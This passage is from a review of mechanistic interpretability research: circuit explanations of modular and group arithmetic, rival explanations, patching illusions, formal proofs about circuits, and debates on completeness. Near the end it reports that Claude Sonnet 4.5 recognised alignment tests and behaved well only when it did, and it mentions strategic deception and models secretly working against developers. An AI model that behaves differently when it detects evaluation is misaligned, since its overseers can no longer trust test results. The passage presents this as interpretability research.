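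Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the supposed clock network had the same disc as the pizza network. In a larger study of 703 trained networks, the neurons in both kinds of transformer usually responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close.

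This is good evidence that the clock was the wrong description of that stage. But the two networks still differed in how much their logits depended on the difference between the numbers (0.17 and 0.85 on Zhong and colleagues' measure). A single account of both networks would need to explain why these values are so far apart.

Three years after the first "full" explanation, He, Wang and colleagues wrote in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. They studied networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron had one frequency, and the phase shift of its output weights was twice that of its input weights.

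Their theory replaces the ReLU function with squaring, which makes the algebra simpler. A neuron with shift φ then outputs (cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ))², and its weight for candidate *c* is cos(*wc* + 2φ). Multiplying the two gives

2 cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + cos(*wc* + 2φ) + ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets helps find the sum. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel across many neurons whose shifts are evenly spread. He et al. compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters. Describing the neurons one at a time would miss the cancellation, even if every description were correct.

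When all frequencies contribute equally and *a* and *b* differ, the vote still leaves two false peaks, at *c* = 2*a* and *c* = 2*b*, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. They come from the factor in front of the brackets. The network still gives the right answer, but the false peaks are part of its mechanism, and the clock formula has no such peaks.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks that learn to add pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and the other modulo 5. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and its output shift equals the sum of its two input shifts. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. A theory of why neurons usually do so must therefore state when it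 holds.

An explanation can also seem incomplete because researchers describe the network in an unsuitable way. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the use of frequencies suited to addition. For a prime modulus, discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With modulus 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the number 3 has exponent 3 and the number 4 has exponent 2. To multiply 3 by 4, we add these exponents and get 5. Exponents repeat every four steps, so 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2. When the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used only a few frequencies, as in addition.

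### Two explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is one case of the more general task of combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five objects form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order of the two shuffles can change the result.

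Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of various groups. They explained the results using representation theory, which assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to each element *g* so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
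3. For each candidate *c*, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c*. The trace is highest when *c* = *ab*.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

For the 120 shuffles, two kinds of trace explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with these two traces alone reduced the loss by 70%. The weights that store the inputs and outputs consisted almost entirely of entries from the two corresponding sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could also extract ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' activity, and they destroyed the network's performance when they ablated the parts their algorithm predicted to be important.

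Stander and colleagues studied the same task with the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They confirmed that the weights were concentrated on a few sets of matrices and that those weights were essential. But they found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They concluded that the network instead counts how many cosets contain both *ab* and *c*.

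For shuffles, one coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first object to the third place. Suppose *ab* gives the order BACDE and *c* gives BACED. They agree in three places, so they share three cosets of this kind. For one of the two important sets of matrices, the trace in Chughtai and colleagues' third step is the number of agreements minus one, which is 2 here. If *c* is the right answer, there are five agreements and the trace is 4. The logits predicted by the two accounts therefore differ only by one. Subtracting one from every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, so no test of the outputs could show whether a network computes a trace or counts cosets.

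Both accounts also predict the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in the weights, because a function that has the same value throughout each coset is automatically concentrated on certain sets of matrices. Ablating those weights would disable either mechanism, so researchers had to look at the intermediate step to tell the accounts apart. Only one account predicts matrix multiplication there.

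Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and found structure missing from both earlier accounts. For shuffles of five objects, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each matrix ρ(*g*) rearranges these vectors just as the shuffle *g* rearranges the objects. Wu and colleagues found a neuron, or several that act together, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors.

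This explains why both teams found support for their accounts. The part of a neuron's input that comes from *a* is the product *v*ᵀρ(*a*)*u*, where *v* is one of the five vectors and *u* is a fixed vector. The product is made from entries of ρ(*a*), as Chughtai and colleagues said. But ρ(*a*) can only move *v* to one of five positions, so the product takes at most five values across the 120 shuffles. All shuffles that give the same value belong to one coset, as Stander and colleagues said.

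Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with less computation than running the network on every input. With the new explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-object task, and the calculation was three times as fast as running every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

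This comparison favours the new account, but the same team proposed it and wrote the proofs for all three. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that none exists. For 55% of the networks, the new account did not guarantee 95% accuracy either. It may be incomplete for those networks, or the proof method may have been too weak.

### Looking for rivals on purpose

In these cases, a second team happened to study the same kind of network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead searched systematically for rival explanations, in networks small enough that they could list every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

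At least two algorithms can do this. One checks that *A* or *B* is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether *A* alone or *B* alone is 1. The table shows their different intermediate values.

| *A*, *B* | First algorithm: *A* or *B* | First algorithm: not both | Second algorithm: only *A* | Second algorithm: only *B* | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
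| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by dividing its activity into a low range for 0 and a high range for 1. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 536 each.

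They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each intermediate value. They tested each match with interchange interventions, the paired swaps that Gupta and colleagues used to train the InterpBench models. In this one network, 159 matches passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

Explanations can therefore differ in the algorithm they give for a behaviour, or in where they place the same algorithm in the network. This is unlike degeneracy in the crab's ganglion, where separate circuits produce the same rhythm by different mechanisms, because here many descriptions fit a single network with fixed weights.

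Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

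The largest counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, the first two readings of a circuit differ only in the final gate. It is "not *X*" in one reading and "*Y* and not *X*" in the other, where *X* and *Y* are the outputs of earlier gates. These gates give different results only when *X* and *Y* are both 0, which never happens in that circuit.

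The test for circuits was also lenient, since a subnetwork only had to give the right answers by itself. Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score could rule out circuits that contain only one of two redundant routes. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss in this way because they had already passed an intervention test.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another reply is that explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or work at different levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

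Choosing the simplest candidate did not single out one explanation in these experiments. For those who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules that account for every state of the network and require a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also suggest testing an explanation against several criteria.

The practical reply works only for predictions someone has tested. Two circuits that agree on all four XOR inputs predict those answers equally well, but they may respond differently when a neuron fails or an input is noisy. Someone who needs to predict those cases can't treat the circuits as interchangeable.

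### Patches that open an unused path

Interventions can also mislead when researchers patch only part of an activation. A concept may correspond to a direction that runs across many neurons, so researchers sometimes replace only the activation's value along that direction. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that this can create an illusion. According to Méloux and colleagues, the concern was that such a patch could activate a dormant pathway and so produce an explanation that misrepresents how the model works.

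A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose part of a network has an activation (*x*, *y*). The value *x* is 1 for a "yes" input and −1 for a "no" input, but no later component uses it. The value *y* does affect the output, but is always 0 on real inputs. The real answer travels by another route, *m*, which is also 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The output is

*m* + 2*y*.

A "yes" input has the activation (1, 0) and a "no" input has (−1, 0). Suppose an experimenter runs the "yes" input and patches in the value from the "no" input along the diagonal direction, in which *x* and *y* increase equally. The "no" activation minus the "yes" activation is (−2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding this to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The output changes from 1 to 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the same output that the "no" input produces.

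The patch took a difference in *x*, which doesn't affect the network's output, and moved part of it into *y*, which the network never normally uses. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network stores its answer along the diagonal. Patching the whole activation would have given (−1, 0) and left the output at 1.

The risk is greater when researchers search for the direction automatically. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions along which patching has the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts. In the example, DAS could select the diagonal because patching along it flips the answer perfectly.

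Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) defended DAS in a reply to Makelov and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues report that the reply made the practical argument, among others, that explanations found with DAS still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that being clear about the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute.

That is reasonable if the goal is to control the network, since the diagonal in the example reliably flips the answer whatever route the effect takes. It does not help someone who wants to know which parts the network normally uses. An explanation based on the diagonal would include two values that don't affect the answer on real inputs and leave out *m*, which alone determines it. A knockout would reveal the mistake, because setting both *x* and *y* to zero leaves every answer unchanged.

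## Mathematical guarantees about circuits

Testing on sampled inputs can show that a circuit rarely differs from the model, but a proof can rule out exceptions across a stated set of inputs. Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of how neural networks perform group multiplication. They followed an earlier method, which uses an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about it.

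### Shortening a proof with an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP block. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to into the output.

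A proof in this setting establishes that

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*.

The proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a general argument that, for any model of this design, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. For a particular model, the calculation gives the lower bound *b*. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by *b* divided by the true accuracy.

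Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs also proves its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of the model. An explanation is useful if it gives a good bound on accuracy with much less computation. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on a larger set of sequences built from the same numbers. Shorter proofs also group small numbers together and replace the attention scores with a simple rising pattern.

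These proofs have to assume that each part the explanation leaves out takes the value that does the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Mean ablation instead sets each part to its average value.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
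| Also simplify the attention scores, without multiplying out their matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The saving grows with longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The second method took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with a true accuracy of about 99.5% as estimated by sampling.

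### How small errors become large bounds

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated the main patterns in these matrices from a remainder that looked like noise. For one model, they compared several ways of calculating a limit on how much the remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores.

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
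| Multiply the four remainders and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the result can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each one can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply together a cheaper measure of each one's size | 2,732 |

On the same scale, a score rises by about 7 when a number increases by 1, and by about 440 when it goes from 0 to 63. The actual remainder is therefore usually too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. The last limit is so loose that it would allow a remainder large enough to reverse any pair.

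The methods that use less compute assume that the errors in the four matrices line up in the most harmful way. Errors that look like noise rarely line up this way, but proving that they don't without multiplying the matrices would require a known structure that prevents it. Gross and colleagues found a better shortcut for this model, but they expect the problem to recur in larger networks.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The limit on the error follows the rule

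error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error in the layer,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit after ten layers is about 2,950, even if the real errors mostly cancel. With current crosscoders, the method gives no useful guarantee for a whole model, though it does give one for a single MLP layer.

### What a loose bound measures

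Gross and colleagues suggest that poor bounds point to gaps in understanding. Some of their results support this. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was generally tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

But a bound can also be loose because the proof is wasteful. In the third proof in the first table, rearranging some sums raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. This used the fact that some quantities vary little, but it did not change the account of how the model finds the largest number. The looseness of a bound therefore reflects the combined shortcomings of the explanation and the proof.

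Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show one way to tell whether a high error limit comes from a weak proof or a large actual error. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for several language models. For each layer, they proved an upper limit on the reconstruction error over a range of activations, and searched for inputs that made the error as large as possible. The true worst-case error lies between the largest error found and the proven limit. In GPT-2, both values rose in later layers, so the weakness of the proof could not be the only reason for the higher limits.

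A tight bound isn't enough to show completeness either. Suppose one route always adds 4 to the right answer's lead, and a second route, which the explanation doesn't describe, never subtracts from it. A proof can then guarantee the right answer every time without establishing that the second route could produce it alone. Pessimal ablation bounds how much an omitted part can reduce the lead, but it doesn't measure how much the part adds.

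The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimating a network's behaviour instead, assuming that its parts have no relevant structure beyond what someone has identified. Mathematicians reason similarly when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it.

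ARC scores such an explanation by adding the bits needed to specify it to the bits of surprise that remain. One example is a network of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the network always computes the opposite of the other reduces it to 23 bits, all of which describe the pattern. Finding structure improves the score, even without a worst-case proof. But someone could still find more structure that changes the estimate, so a good score does not guarantee that the explanation is complete.

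### Circuits that hold over a whole range

Gross and colleagues proved how accurate a model is. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to its model. They offer two guarantees, which can also be combined:

- *Input guarantee.* The outputs of the circuit and the model differ by at most δ on every input within a distance ε of some chosen examples. Everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, which was zero in the main experiments.
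- *Patching guarantee.* On each chosen example, the outputs differ by at most δ whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, provided that the model can produce those values on some input in a stated range.

The patching guarantee doesn't require choosing a single replacement value, a choice that strongly affects ordinary faithfulness scores. To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on the difference between the model's and the circuit's outputs over the whole range at once.

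They tested the method on small image classifiers. The circuit components were single neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. The table shows how often circuits from ordinary searches met each guarantee, and the average time to find a circuit that provably met it.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that met the input guarantee | Mean-ablation circuits that met the patching guarantee | Time for a certified circuit (input / patching) |
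|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 33.3% | 50 / 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 55.7% | 10 / 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 40.5% | 17 / 48 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 63.3% | 3 / 3 minutes |

The certified circuits had between 5 and 66 components on average, about as many as the ordinary circuits, which took less than a second to find. Most ordinary circuits failed the input guarantee even though they matched the model on the sampled images.

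The input guarantee covers only small changes to the chosen images, not every picture of a traffic sign. A certificate for a set of filters doesn't describe what happens inside any of them. The networks are far smaller than language models, which verifiers can currently handle only in pieces. Ladner and Althoff obtained limits for single layers of models with over a billion parameters, but could not yet connect the layers into a guarantee for a whole model. They add that even a faithful replacement may have too few features to represent something unsafe.

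### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues also guarantee that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in four increasingly strict senses. Their example network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and six components whose outputs are combined with XOR. A outputs *y*, B and C each output *x*, D and E each output *x* XOR *y*, and F always outputs 0. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the network outputs *y*.

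| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | A |

The circuit with A, B and C fails the third requirement because B and C cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves A, which works alone.

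Stricter notions of minimality generally require more checks. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while finding a locally minimal one can take a number that grows with the square of that size. Removing components one by one produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack this property, since an added component can make the answer less likely. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when their two guarantees are combined, under certain conditions on the ranges the guarantees cover.

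One way to look for the smallest circuit is to search for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set is a lower limit on circuit size. In some experiments, the circuits found were exactly that small.

Minimality can conflict with completeness. If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, each one alone is a cardinally minimal circuit. The complete circuit contains both, and it isn't even quasi-minimal, because removing either component leaves it faithful.

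### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against some of these changes. They run an existing search 1,000 times, and in each run every example has probability *p* of being deleted from the dataset. They keep a component if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and certify it as outside the circuit if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise they abstain and also leave the component out of the final circuit.

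Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces *r* examples. With probability *p*ʳ, the random deletions remove every changed example, and the search sees the same data as before. A component's share of the runs can therefore change by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as *p*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ, which gives

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

In the main image experiments, *p* was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so the certificate covered only one change to the dataset. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues certified up to 59 changes. The statistical confidence was 99.9%. Because they reused calculations, the method needed only about 2.4 times as much computation as one ordinary search.

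They state that a certified component's status cannot change within this limit, but the formula guarantees only that most runs still agree. For example, if a search includes a certain head unless one unusual prompt is present, adding that prompt would lower the share of runs that include the head from 100% to 60%. Most runs would still include it, but the share would be below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would abstain and drop the head.

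A stable circuit can also be incomplete, because a search can make the same mistake every time. A method that relies on noising can miss both heads of an OR gate in every run, and the procedure would certify both as outside the circuit. Another method might pick one head in half the runs and its backup in the other half, in which case the procedure would abstain on both and leave them out of the final circuit.

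The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. In GPT-2 small, a certified circuit with 12.9% of the edges solved every IOI test prompt, while the ordinary search needed 30% of the edges to do the same. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, an image classifier was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits were right 94% of the time. But each circuit was tested only on images from its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles could score 100% by always answering "crocodile". The circuits also leave out whatever makes the full network fail on 93% of these photographs. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account.

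### How hard an exact check would be

Verifiers may become faster, but some questions about circuits are inherently difficult. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to answer such questions grows with the size of a multi-layer perceptron in the worst case, treating each neuron as a component.

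| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the network's output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a set of at most *k* neurons that overlaps every such circuit, whatever its size? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same after removing any *k* or fewer neurons from a set *H*? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
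| Which neurons form a quasi-minimal circuit? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any of the first three questions. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check but apparently hard to find. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample proves the answer is "no", but confirming a "yes" is apparently hard. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

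The question about removing neurons from *H* is the closest to a test for backups. Wang and colleagues' incompleteness test, which Adolfi and colleagues did not analyse, also covers every subset of a circuit, so using it to confirm that a circuit is complete would also mean ruling out every counterexample.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about these problem classes, no efficient method can reliably come close to the smallest circuit. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. They suggest that one-at-a-time methods such as ACDC often give interesting results because these methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can still contain many unnecessary neurons.

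These are worst-case results, so a trained network could have structure that makes the questions easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The backup question also becomes manageable for a single input when *H* is small, however large the rest of the network is. With 20 suspected neurons, there are about a million combinations to remove, and a computer can test them all. The result would be exact for those neurons and that input, but would not cover backups outside *H*.

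## How much completeness researchers ask for

Nobody can check a large network exactly, so researchers have to decide how much an explanation may leave out. They disagree, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, thinks the field should still aim to understand networks fully. He asks for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it can perform the task with everything else ablated, and necessary if the rest of the model can't do so without it.

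One of Gao's reasons is that knowing the mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Another is that future models will probably differ from today's, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He also thinks progress is measurable. The strictest tests currently give every explanation a score of zero, so there is plenty of room to improve.

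One objection is that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind. To be certain of the answer to even one question, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Approximate answers are easier to get, but still hard because of self-repair and components that work against the right answer.

A circuit can also pass tests of necessity and sufficiency without being complete. If two smaller routes cancel each other, the main route alone scores the same as the full model, and removing it leaves a logit difference of 0. The main route passes both tests, but an explanation that lists only this route omits the other two.

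### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues made the standard easier to meet by changing the models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

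They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node can be one neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the circuit's size low. A node that is switched off takes its average value over the whole training distribution. This removes more of the information that a task's prompts share than averaging within sentence templates, as Wang and colleagues did, so the circuit has to supply more of that information itself.

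The target was usually a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit hurt performance so much that the model probably has no full backup elsewhere. But the target is for task performance, not agreement with the model on each prompt, and a search for the smallest circuit that reaches it can drop parts that contribute a little.

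In the 12-node circuit for closing strings, an early MLP block computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head at the end of the string uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The two neurons and two attention channels that do this have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The explanation may cover string closing well, but these components could also contribute to other behaviours through the other 32 edges.

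A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat |
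| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | Nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error and then produced both in the model. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions about unusual inputs are better evidence for the explanation than a good score on familiar ones.

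The simplified diagram in this explanation shows seven nodes and four edges, but Gao and colleagues mention another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that their description leaves out. In a few cases they also removed nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They chose the three circuits by hand because these looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each.

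### The gap to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train a frontier model this way. They hope smaller sparse models will reveal patterns that also occur in dense ones.

They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Learned maps called bridges translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. Part of the training runs one model up to a certain layer and the other from there on, and penalises differences between the combination's predictions and the dense model's.

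In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with the other mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The sparse model's values therefore correspond to something that influences the dense model's answers, but other routes in the dense model could influence the same answers.

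Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. It also notes that one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so its role in one task may be only part of what it does.

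Dense models may be easier to understand than this comparison suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers can study a dense model's neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He helped start an OpenAI project that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

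Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs only because their original job grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his account a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but points out that researchers originally took up interpretability to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts they use to study the neurons. The post cites a Goodfire experiment in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This small average increase could hide a rare behaviour that depends on the removed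 activations. Knowing each neuron's main function would also not explain how the neurons work together.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the opposing position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team has given up the goal of reverse engineering whole networks and now judges its work by whether it helps with a concrete problem. They call this problem a proxy task because it stands in for one they expect in future models.

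Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on this model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations related to being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism around it.

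The DeepMind team also describes what went wrong without such tasks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a given improvement made possible. The team had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, but the team learned more from testing it than from reducing the error.

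Nanda and his co-authors think that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the heuristics or bound them. The choice matters because a bound limits what the heuristics could do, while ignoring them leaves open whether they cause a rare failure.

Success on a proxy task can also mislead. The post's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The Sonnet result has a similar weakness. If the direction itself contains concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and his co-authors doubt this but say that researchers need to check for it. That check requires knowing more about the intervention than its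 effect on the score.

One commenter objected that researchers have rarely predicted the uses of important discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work in advance. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should pursue curiosity-driven work. It presents full reverse engineering as one bet among several and argues only that more researchers should work on practical problems.

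### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a complete account of a model's mechanisms, including through its attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. He writes that a complete account has proved difficult, but most of his reasons for the change concern what developers now need.

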